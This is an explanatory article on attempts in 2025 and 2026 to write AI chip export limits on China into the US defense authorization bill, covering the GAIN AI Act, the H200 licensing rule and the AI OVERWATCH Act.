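# Efforts to add AI chip export restrictions to the 2026 US defense policy bill

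## How chip export controls and the annual defense bill work

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets US defense policy and authorizes defense spending. During 2026 lawmakers from both parties tried to use it to limit the sale of artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Until then the executive branch had set those limits, imposing them in 2022 and relaxing them in January 2026, but the lawmakers wanted Congress to set them by law. A similar attempt, the GAIN AI Act, had failed in 2025. The new effort gained momentum in November 2026 after a spy scandal around Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. In early December news outlets reported an agreement to put chip measures into the bill, which still needed a final vote in each chamber and the president's signature.

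The bill that Congress negotiated during 2026 is the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. It is H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate. The fiscal 2026 act came out of the previous round of negotiations and did not include the GAIN AI Act.

### Who decides what may leave the country

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated part of that power to the president. For chips, it did so through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers "dual-use" goods, meaning products with both civilian and military applications. Congress repeatedly let earlier versions of this law expire. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), presidents ran the system on emergency powers for nearly all of the 24 years before 2018. ECRA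 has no expiry date. Congress has made export law through a defense bill before, passing ECRA as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules that implement the act. It keeps a list of controlled products, each with a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. The classification number and the destination determine whether an exporter needs a license.

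A company that needs an export license applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Within nine days, BIS must grant or deny the application, return it, ask for more information or pass it to other agencies. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and silence counts as no objection. BIS makes the ordinary decisions, but if the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency body called the Operating Committee decides. A department can appeal the chair's decision to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. The process must finish within 90 days, although requests for information can pause that period and the president has no deadline.

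Officials review a license application under the policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has set for that product and country. They may apply a presumption of denial, which means they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, or case-by-case review, which means they judge the application on its facts. The policy also affects how many companies apply. In its January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip to case-by-case review for China. It estimated that the change would bring 100 more applications a year, because it expected companies to be more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

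### Scoring a chip

A control that listed chips by name would miss every new model, so the rules mostly work with a score, called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

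MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. AI models consist largely of this step. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count each step as two operations. So in practice, you multiply the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each input.

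Multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable. A chip can typically process twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones, because each is half the size. So 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a score of 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest part of 3A090 whatever its size. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 4,800 also fall under it if they have a high enough "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves in and out of the chip's memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided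 the exporter meets the rule's other conditions. Chips above either limit still face a presumption of denial.

Now the sum for the H200. Nvidia's specifications list 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips over zeros in the data, and the BIS formula ignores the shortcut. Without it the speed is half as high, 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. (Anyone who forgets to halve the figure gets 31,664 and puts the chip on the wrong side of the line.)

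Blackwell is the next generation. Nvidia lists the combined speed of a system with eight Blackwell B200 chips as 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is 9,000 trillion per chip with sparsity, or 4,500 trillion without it. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on data-center hardware, lists the same two figures per chip. Multiplying 4,500 by the bit length of 8 gives a score of 36,000.

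| | H200 | Blackwell B200 | Limit for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity | 1,979 | 4,500 | none |
| TPP | 15,832 | 36,000 | below 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 4,800 | 8,000 | below 6,500 |

The H200 and B200 both score far above 4,800, so exporting either to China requires a license. The H200's score is about a quarter below the 21,000 threshold, while the B200's is about 70 percent above it.

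### A rule and a statute

BIS set the 21,000 figure and can change it. ECRA exempts export rules from the usual requirements to publish a proposal, invite comments and wait before the rule takes effect. The January 2026 rule took effect the day it appeared in the Federal Register.

There is a decent case for this freedom. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced the H200 rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". A performance threshold that usefully separates two generations of chips in 2026 may no longer be useful in 2029. BIS can also correct mistakes quickly. In early 2025 it fixed an error in the license table for 3A090 less than four weeks after publishing it.

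A president can loosen a rule as fast as tighten it, which is a problem for lawmakers who want strict limits. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the Biden administration imposed license requirements in 2022, President Trump discussed chip purchases with China's leader Xi Jinping in October 2025, and Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. The BIS rule followed a month later, and Congress did not vote on any of these changes.

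A statute, by contrast, can set a limit that officials cannot waive. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jim Banks and five other senators introduced in April, would order BIS to deny every license to send a data-center chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more to China and certain other countries. If it became law, no official could approve the sale of a B200 to a Chinese company, and the president could not allow one as part of a trade deal. Only another act of Congress could lift the ban outright. The bill defines TPP as the control list defined it on 1 January 2026, so BIS could not loosen the limit by changing how it calculates TPP.

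Even so, the bill would let BIS change the technical limits without a new law, starting two years after the government delivers a strategy report that the bill requires. BIS would first have to find that the change would not harm national security, consult Congress at least 30 days ahead, and win a majority vote of the Operating Committee. The vote would give the other departments more say than they have in ordinary license disputes, where the committee's chair decides alone and the others can only appeal.

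### From committee draft to final vote

Congress enacted a defense authorization act for 64 consecutive fiscal years through 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The act authorizes spending, but separate appropriations bills provide the money. It also includes a great deal of policy, and the fiscal 2025 act was 794 pages long.

The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write a draft, working from the president's budget request. They then hold a "markup", a meeting at which members debate and vote on amendments. The House committee does this in public, while the Senate committee mostly meets behind closed doors. The House markup normally takes twelve to twenty hours, according to Thornberry (2021), a former chairman of that committee. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that members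 got through about 900 amendments in 14 hours on 4 June before approving the fiscal 2027 bill by 44 votes to 12.

Each draft then goes to the full chamber, at least in theory. In the House, a special rule decides which amendments may come up, sometimes hundreds, and members adopt many in batches. The Senate has a harder time because it normally needs every senator's consent to set the terms of debate, and without that it needs 60 of 100 votes to limit debate. Floor votes on single amendments are therefore scarce, so the committee's leaders collect amendments they can agree on into a manager's package, which is added to the bill as a whole. A senator with a chip proposal would much rather have it in that package than wait for a floor vote, which may never happen.

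Both chambers must pass the same text. The formal method is a conference committee of members from each chamber. Alternatively, the chambers can trade versions until they match, which in practice means private talks between the chair and the senior minority member of each armed services committee. In 2026 these four were Roger Wicker and Jack Reed in the Senate and Mike Rogers and Adam Smith in the House. The leaders of the two chambers step in on questions that the four cannot settle or that reach beyond defense, as chip exports do. The talks can start before the full Senate votes on its bill. When *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two bills in mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate version had come only from committee.

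A provision adopted at an earlier stage may still be dropped. The House put a provision on renaming army bases into its fiscal 2026 bill, but it was not in the final act. Negotiators can also add text that neither chamber has voted on. Members then receive a very long bill, usually with no chance to amend it, and vote yes or no on the whole.

### Whose approval a chip measure needs

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, rather than the armed services committees, have jurisdiction over export controls. The Banking Committee's role dates to 1949, when its predecessor handled the first peacetime export control law. Controls at that time served largely to stop foreign buyers from depleting scarce American goods and pushing up prices. The committee still handles the subject. The Senate referred the AI OVERWATCH Act to it, and its hearings, such as *Protecting America’s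 AI Advantage*, cover the oversight of export controls.

These committees of jurisdiction can delay a defense bill that covers their subjects. In the House, they have a right to examine such a bill before it reaches the floor, according to the Congressional Research Service. So House Armed Services typically requires a letter from the other committee's chair waiving that right before it will consider an amendment within that committee's jurisdiction. Without the letter, the amendment can fail immediately. At the June 2026 markup, the committee ruled many Democratic amendments out of order, usually over jurisdiction.

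The same courtesy applies in the private talks later in the year, when the four negotiators normally ask the leaders of the committee of jurisdiction to approve a measure before adding it to the bill. This is a custom, and the leaders of a chamber could override a reluctant chair, but they would antagonize a colleague whose help they need on other bills. So a chair can stall a measure that has plenty of votes by saying nothing. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of Senate Banking, therefore made news on 3 December 2026 when he first signaled support for the chip bills. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted Politico's description of "a significant endorsement".

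### Must-pass bills and veto threats

Supporters of chip export restrictions try to attach them to the defense bill mainly because a separate chip bill would need its own time on the Senate floor and quite possibly 60 votes, and the majority leader could delay it indefinitely. The defense bill gets floor time every year because nearly everyone in Congress wants it to pass, so sponsors of other measures try to add them to it too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), sent to the four negotiators in October, backed provisions on shoplifting gangs, the Export-Import Bank and a cybersecurity law due to expire in December.

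A must-pass bill also gives a measure some protection from a veto, because the president cannot strike out individual provisions. Vetoing the NDAA over chips would mean rejecting everything else in it. Congress can also override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, as it did nine days after Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 act in December 2020.

A veto threat has most of its effect while the bill is still being negotiated. The negotiators want the bill to become law before the end of the year, and the easiest way to remove the risk of a veto is to drop the disputed clause. The White House only has to convince a handful of people in private that the clause is not worth the fight, and no member has to vote against it publicly. In 2025 the White House strenuously objected to a provision protecting the bargaining rights of federal workers, and Roll Call reported that the House committee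 was voting on the same idea again in June 2026. Sponsors of a chip measure need either the president's consent or enough support in both parties that the negotiators stop believing the veto threat.

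## 2025: the GAIN AI Act passes the Senate and is dropped

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, which failed in 2025, would have let chipmakers keep selling to China as long as American customers got the first chance to buy. As written, it was milder than the bans lawmakers proposed in 2026. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, sponsored it with Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Banks promoted it in the president's language, calling it "simply an American first amendment" on Steve Bannon's podcast, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

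The administration had planned to block exports of the H20, a less advanced chip that Nvidia made for China, but allowed them after Huang lobbied at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* described the bill as an attempt to deal with that reversal.

### What a chipmaker would have had to certify

Banks and Warren filed their text on 2 September 2025, and the Congressional Record (2025) prints it in full. It covered chips well below the total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 that marks the strictest existing controls. A chip counted as advanced if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A chip also qualified if its memory bandwidth alone was at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. The memory test would have covered the H20 (Tom's Hardware,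 *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill*, 2025).

Sellers would have needed a license to send such a chip anywhere except to countries in three groups that BIS already treated more leniently. The certification would have applied only to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, including China, and to any country that hosted, or intended to host, a military or intelligence facility tied to an embargoed country.

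Suppose Nvidia had agreed to sell 10,000 H20s to a Chinese internet company. Under the GAIN AI Act, it would first have had to post a notice of the price and quantity, visible to American buyers, and wait at least 15 business days. If two American startups had each asked for 3,000 chips on the posted terms, they would have had priority, leaving at most 4,000 for the Chinese company. BIS would have run an online portal for these notices and requests, with procedures for combining small requests to match a large lot.

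Besides making the offer, Nvidia would have had to certify that no American buyer was waiting for the H20 or a comparable chip. It would also have had to certify that it could not foresee the sale creating a new backlog or reducing production capacity for American orders, and that it was not giving foreign buyers better terms. According to Tom's Hardware, the version that went into the Senate's package also required that the export not help foreign companies undercut American competitors abroad. BIS would have had to deny any application without the certification, and an application that included it would still have needed BIS's approval.

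The bill's effect therefore depended heavily on the word "backlog", which the September text did not define. If American buyers are nearly always waiting for Nvidia's chips, exporters cannot honestly sign the certificate, and a rule giving American buyers priority becomes, in effect, an export ban.

In a letter to the party leaders of both chambers on 5 September, John Neuffer, the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the certification "virtually impossible" to make (Neuffer, 2025). Chipmakers build many chips to order, so the ordinary production time might count as a backlog. Any American could stall an export indefinitely just by signaling an interest in buying. Publishing prices and customers would raise antitrust problems. Neuffer also objected that the bill would cover chips for gaming consoles and extend license requirements to more than 140 new countries.

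Supporters later conceded much of this. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), had a revised House version ready by the end of October. The table compares that draft, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), with the text that Banks and Warren filed.

| | Senate text, 2 September | House draft, 30 October |
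|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Any chip above the thresholds | Only chips designed or marketed for data centers |
| Exports that need a license under the bill | To all countries outside three favored groups | To countries of concern, and to companies with headquarters or a parent there |
| Meaning of "backlog" | Not defined | A contract, purchase order or formal request that the seller cannot fill within normal lead times |
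| What an American buyer must do | Ask to buy on the posted terms | Ask, then take material steps to complete the purchase within 15 business days |
| How far ahead the seller must foresee shortages | No limit | 12 months |
| Companies with an exemption | None | "Trusted" US companies, for exports to other countries |

The exemption would have helped cloud companies most, because they own data centers around the world. A US company could have earned trusted status by meeting security standards, keeping no more than half of its computing power abroad, limiting ownership from countries of concern to 10 percent and submitting to an annual audit or attestation. It could then have shipped chips to its own data centers anywhere except countries of concern without the licenses that existing rules required. The bill, which was meant to restrict Nvidia's sales, would therefore also have loosened export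 controls for Nvidia's biggest customers.

### A Senate vote without a vote on chips

GAIN did not go through the Banking Committee, and Neuffer complained that its backers had added it outside the regular order of committee review. It reached the Senate bill through a manager's amendment that Roger Wicker, the chair of Senate Armed Services, proposed on 4 September to replace his committee's whole text. GAIN was on page 80 of the amendment, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

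On 9 October the Senate accepted the replacement by unanimous consent and passed the bill by 77 votes to 20 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2026 NDAA*, 2026). Banks said the next day that his amendments "give American companies first access to advanced AI" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks' Secures Key Legislation in Senate-Passed National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025). Warren said that small businesses and startups would no longer have to wait behind China's technology giants.

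The 77 votes were for the whole defense bill, and no senator had to go on record about chips. Washington Technology described the package as a set of noncontroversial amendments, although David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had spent part of September urging Senate Republicans to take GAIN out. The October vote showed that no senator was willing to hold up the bill over GAIN, but not how many would fight the White House to keep it.

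The House had already passed its own bill on 10 September, by 231 votes to 196. Supporters had proposed adding GAIN to that bill too, according to the letter from Neuffer, but the version that passed did not include it. When Banks and Warren went into the final negotiation, therefore, only the Senate's bill included GAIN.

### Were American buyers going without?

Nvidia mainly argued that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. "Our sales to customers worldwide do not deprive U.S. customers of anything," a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware in September. The company also said that selling the H20 did not affect its ability to supply its other products. It compared GAIN to the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework for global chip export controls that the Trump administration had scrapped.

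Huang had made this harder to believe by saying on an earnings call that "the buzz is, everything is sold out" and describing AI startups scrambling for capacity, according to Transformer. Nvidia later said the shortage was in the computing time that cloud companies rent out, not in the chips it sells. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, made a similar point. Strong demand for rented chips does not prove that Nvidia cannot supply new ones, and a wait of some months may be normal for such a complicated product.

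Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Transformer that demand for Nvidia's chips had exceeded what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could make since 2022, so any chip sold to China would have come at the expense of a buyer elsewhere. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund added that the H20 and the Blackwell chips have the same components and are made in the same factories, so Nvidia could, in theory, make fewer of one and more of the other.

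These claims conflict less than they seem to. Nvidia could truthfully say that H20s already in a warehouse took nothing from Americans who wanted Blackwells. Allen and McGrail were talking about future production, where the supporters have the stronger argument if factory capacity was the bottleneck. But if Nvidia was right that no Americans were waiting, the certificate would have meant little more for the company than a three-week delay and the publication of its terms. Nvidia's fiercest objection makes more sense if some American buyer would nearly always have been waiting, or could have pretended to be.

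Other critics doubted the whole approach, whether or not there was a shortage. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from CSIS, Allen's think tank, objected that the bill would restrict even chips that posed no threat to national security. That is a fair criticism of the September text, because a chip's danger in Chinese hands does not depend on whether American buyers also want it. The bill would have allowed H20 sales to China once American demand was met, even if the chip was too dangerous to sell there. The case for the bill was purely commercial if the chip was harmless.

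### Nvidia and the White House against the bill

Technology companies did not take a shared position on the bill. In October, Transformer found that none of the major AI developers had published a formal statement on GAIN. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, thought the developers were afraid of their supplier, Nvidia, which he said "can move you to the back of the line."

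By mid-November, Microsoft had publicly backed the GAIN AI Act, officials at Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that they supported it, and the AI company Anthropic was also in favor. Meta, Google and Trump had taken no position. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Microsoft and Amazon stood to gain from both a better place in the queue for chips and the exemption for trusted companies. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) put Nvidia's lobbying spending for the year at $3.5 million, a small sum for the world's most valuable company.

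Having the White House on its side helped Nvidia more. Sacks argued that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips would do more for the United States than limiting sales. According to Akin, the administration also worried that GAIN would undercut its plan to flood world markets with American technology and would conflict with recent chip deals with China. On 19 November, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the White House Office of Legislative Affairs had joined Sacks's effort, and that officials were calling key lawmakers, including House majority leader Steve Scalise, to tell them to oppose the bill. Axios already rated the bill's chances "slim to none".

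Huang came to Washington on 3 December. He met Trump to discuss export controls and went to the Capitol to see the Senate Banking Committee (Mason, Nellis and Sophia, 2025, *Jensen Huang Held White House, Capitol Meetings on Export Controls*). He told reporters outside the office of Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, that he was in town to "answer questions about AI". After seeing Trump, he called GAIN "even more detrimental to the United States" than the diffusion rule and said lawmakers were wise to back away from it, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*.

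The timing doesn't really support the idea that Huang's meeting with the president killed the bill, although TechRadar gives that impression by placing the removal shortly after the meeting. The White House had been working against GAIN for more than two months, and its legislative office had been making calls for at least two weeks. On the day of the meeting, Bloomberg reported that the provision was already out of the text, in an article that Transport Topics carried as *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Huang's lobbying probably mattered more in the preceding months, when it helped persuade the administration to adopt his view of the Chinese market. Banks would challenge him over that lobbying a year later.

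Congressional leaders gave little public explanation for dropping GAIN. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) makes clear that Scalise was talking about a plan to block state AI laws, not GAIN, when he said on 2 December that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for a measure. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chair, celebrated the China provisions in the final text in a 7 December statement that does not mention GAIN.

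### What stayed in, and why

The final text still contained several restrictions aimed at China. In *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, a review of the AI provisions for the legal site Lawfare, Kraus (2026) found a ban on AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek across the Defense Department, and a narrower ban on its app in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. Another section phases in restrictions, from 2028, on the department's purchases of advanced batteries with Chinese technology or components. Scott's own Protect Our Bases Act tightened the review of foreign land purchases near military sites.

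Kraus thought the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, might be the most significant of these measures. It limits American investment in Chinese work on AI, semiconductors, high-performance computing and other sensitive technologies. The Treasury Department can forbid some investments and require investors to report others. Much of this was already happening under President Biden's 2023 order. The new law gave the program a firm legal basis and $150 million a year for two years, and extended it to more countries and technologies. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), the law did not immediately change any existing rules, and Treasury had until March 2027 to issue new ones.

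The Senate's bill included an earlier version of the investment limits, the FIGHT China Act, but the House's bill did not, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). GAIN had also been only in the Senate's bill, and both measures had sponsors in both parties. GAIN's absence from the House bill therefore cannot explain why negotiators left it out but kept the investment limits.

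The White House's positions on the two measures can explain most of why the investment limits stayed in the bill and GAIN was dropped. Scott presented the investment limits as part of the administration's "America First investment policy" in the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025). Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, likewise said they wrote the White House's own plans into law. GAIN contradicted the administration's plans for chip exports. Lawfare later attributed its removal to lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. Because both wanted GAIN removed, nobody can say whether either would have succeeded alone.

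The committee of jurisdiction probably mattered as well. Scott, the chair whose approval the negotiators needed, had cosponsored the FIGHT China Act, while GAIN had bypassed his committee. The investment program was also familiar, because the government had been considering one for several years, as the law firm Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) noted, and investors were already subject to a version of it. GAIN, by contrast, was three months old, its wording was still changing in late October, and it threatened the sales of one very large company.

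The administration could keep a chip measure out of the defense bill more easily than it could add a measure it wanted. Trump also wanted Congress to block state AI laws, but Republicans gave up on doing that through the bill that same week, after Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors fought it.

### The final votes and the H200

The leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the final text without a formal conference committee. The Congressional Research Service dates its release to 8 December, though Scott was describing its contents by 7 December. The House passed the bill on 10 December by 312 votes to 112, and the Senate followed on 17 December. Trump signed it the next day.

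The Senate vote was 77 to 20, the same as in October, when GAIN was still in the bill, though individual senators may have changed sides. Banks voted yes. His office's *Banks Votes to Pass the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) lists nine provisions he had secured, including a small nuclear reactor program for the Navy and limits on cellphones in classrooms for military children, but first access to AI chips was no longer among them.

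Supporters of tighter controls were already moving on to a different kind of bill. Transport Topics reported that lawmakers were working on the Secure and Feasible Exports Act, which would write the existing limits on chip sales to China into law. As negotiators finished the defense bill, the White House was weighing whether to change those limits and let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Trump decided in December to allow the sales, and BIS set out the terms the following month. The H200's memory is more than three times as fast as GAIN's threshold, so GAIN would have required Nvidia to offer those chips to American buyers first.

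## January to June 2026: the H200 rule and the AI OVERWATCH Act

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let American companies apply to sell Nvidia's H200 chip and AMD's comparable MI325X to China. It attached conditions that resembled parts of the failed GAIN AI Act, and the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) later said the rule included GAIN's "core principles". But BIS could loosen those conditions at any time. Six days after the rule took effect, a House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write conditions on chip sales into law and give Congress notice before BIS issued each license.

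### What H200 exporters must promise

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, its head justified the change by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify a list of facts and support them with data. An application without the certification is reviewed under the presumption of denial.

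Nvidia would have to certify that selling H200s to China will not delay any existing or new order from American customers for any of its advanced chips, or take factory capacity away from chips meant for those customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security allows for normal lead times, which addresses one of the chip industry's complaints about the similar certification in GAIN.

The rule also caps exports of each chip to China and Macau at half of what American customers have received, for use in the United States, since the chip first went on sale. BIS measures both amounts in total processing performance (TPP), but for a single model the cap works out to one chip exported for every two received at home. Joe Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, estimated that the cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice the expected output of Chinese factories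 in 2026. Supporters of tighter limits sometimes use a much larger number. According to FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement by a hawkish advocacy group, exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If Khawam's estimate is right, the cap would keep sales far below three million.

Before a shipment leaves the country, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. It may test a sample it picks from each batch.

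The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, describe the physical security of the site, and obtain the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers. Screening matters most when the buyer is a cloud company, because a military institute could rent an H200 from it. The exporter must therefore give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

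The 25 percent charge on these sales is separate from the rule. Trump announced it on 8 December 2025 as a fee for allowing the exports, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) noted that the administration then imposed it as a tariff on imported chips, using the same performance thresholds as the rule.

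An import tariff can apply to chips bound for China because only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review. Chips shipped to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia therefore has to bring H200s from the factory in Taiwan to the United States, where the tariff applies and the laboratory can test them, before sending them to China. The reason for this detour may be that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Critics have still questioned whether the tariff is legal.

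Critics also doubted that anyone could enforce the exporters' promises. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who saw "significant verification challenges". Khawam also notes that buyers can redirect chips once they are in China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the only sensible policy was to sell China no AI chips. The conditions are strict as written, but much of the evidence that they are being met would come from the Chinese buyer and be passed on by an American company that wants to make the sale.

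Beijing was also delaying the trade. It told Chinese technology companies to pause their H200 orders in December, and later approved some purchases but reportedly required the companies to buy Chinese chips as well.

### Two versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. All six original cosponsors were Republicans, including John Moolenaar and the chair of the House intelligence committee. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) presented the bill as an extension of the arms sale reviews that Congress has carried out since 1976.

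Mast's first version of the bill did not ban any chip. A Blackwell could have been sold to China by the same procedure as an H200, provided the administration vouched for the sale and Congress did not block it. The committee added the ban on 21 January 2026 as part of an agreement between the parties, then approved the bill 42 to 2. Republicans Rich McCormick and Andy Barr voted no and Darrell Issa voted present, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, supported the bill once it included the ban, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026).

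Axios called this a two-year ban, while Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) said "at least two years", which is closer. The ban itself would have no end date. Two years is how long BIS would have to wait, after the required strategy report, before changing the thresholds. (A July draft cut the period to 18 months, according to a news item that the Office of Sen. Jim Banks posted.)

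Before the committee voted, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill over two days in strikingly similar words. Two of their posts had the same typing error, a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI". Khawam reports that the publication Model Republic linked several of the accounts to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before, but did not identify who had paid for this one. Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions". Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. The campaign had little effect on the committee, but the bill still needed time on the House floor, and majority leader Steve Scalise had not taken a position on it.

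Banks and Warren introduced their version, S. 4456, on 30 April with two more senators from each party. They kept the ban but left out the procedure for blocking individual licenses, which had been the main feature of Mast's original bill.

### Covered and restricted chips

The U.S. Senate bill divides data-center chips into two classes. A chip is a *covered integrated circuit* if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if it meets one of the two combinations of lower TPP and performance density that GAIN used. It is also covered if it can transfer at least 1,400 gigabytes per second to and from memory, 1,100 over its other connections, or 1,700 for the two combined. BIS could license these chips for China, but only after certifying the sale to Congress.

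A *restricted integrated circuit* is a covered chip that BIS could not license for China. These include every chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. They also include smaller chips with a performance density of at least 21, so a company could not avoid the limit by splitting a powerful design into several small chips.

The bill is stricter on new chips. A chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 would be restricted if it reached the ordinary processing thresholds for a covered chip. Nvidia could therefore keep applying to sell the H200, but could not sell a new chip with a third of the H200's processing score.

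Khawam says this guards against chips that companies design to fall just below a limit, as Nvidia did with the H20, and concludes that future chips could not be "designed around the rules". The text doesn't quite achieve that, because the test for new chips ignores memory speed. Khawam notes elsewhere that the H20 probably falls below the processing thresholds. A new chip with the same modest processing power and fast memory would be covered but not restricted, and BIS could still license it.

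| Chip | Class under S. 4456 | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Covered, because of its memory | Possible after certification and notice |
| H200 | Covered | Possible after certification and notice |
| Blackwell B200 | Restricted | Banned |
| New 2026 chip with a TPP of 5,000 | Restricted | Banned |
| New 2026 chip with the H20's specifications | Covered | Possible after certification and notice |

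The bill's countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any other country under a US arms embargo that the secretary of state adds. Its limits would also apply to those countries' companies abroad. For example, the same procedure would apply whether a company headquartered in China wanted H200s for a data center in Shanghai or in Malaysia.

### What the Commerce Department would have to certify

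The January rule makes the exporter responsible for the promises. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, the government would have to make its own. At least 30 days before approving a license for a covered chip, BIS would have to send the application and the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. The notice period would be 60 days for anything sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is often away. Working with the other departments that review licenses, BIS would have to certify that:

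- there are enforceable means of ensuring that the buyer has not supported, does not support and will not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, directly or indirectly, and the US government has no information to the contrary;
- the sale will not harm the US defense industry, including the supply of AI chips and their main components to Americans;
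- the sale will not harm America's technological lead, or its lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power;
- the sale will not harm national security.

BIS would also have to send the analysis behind each of these certifications.

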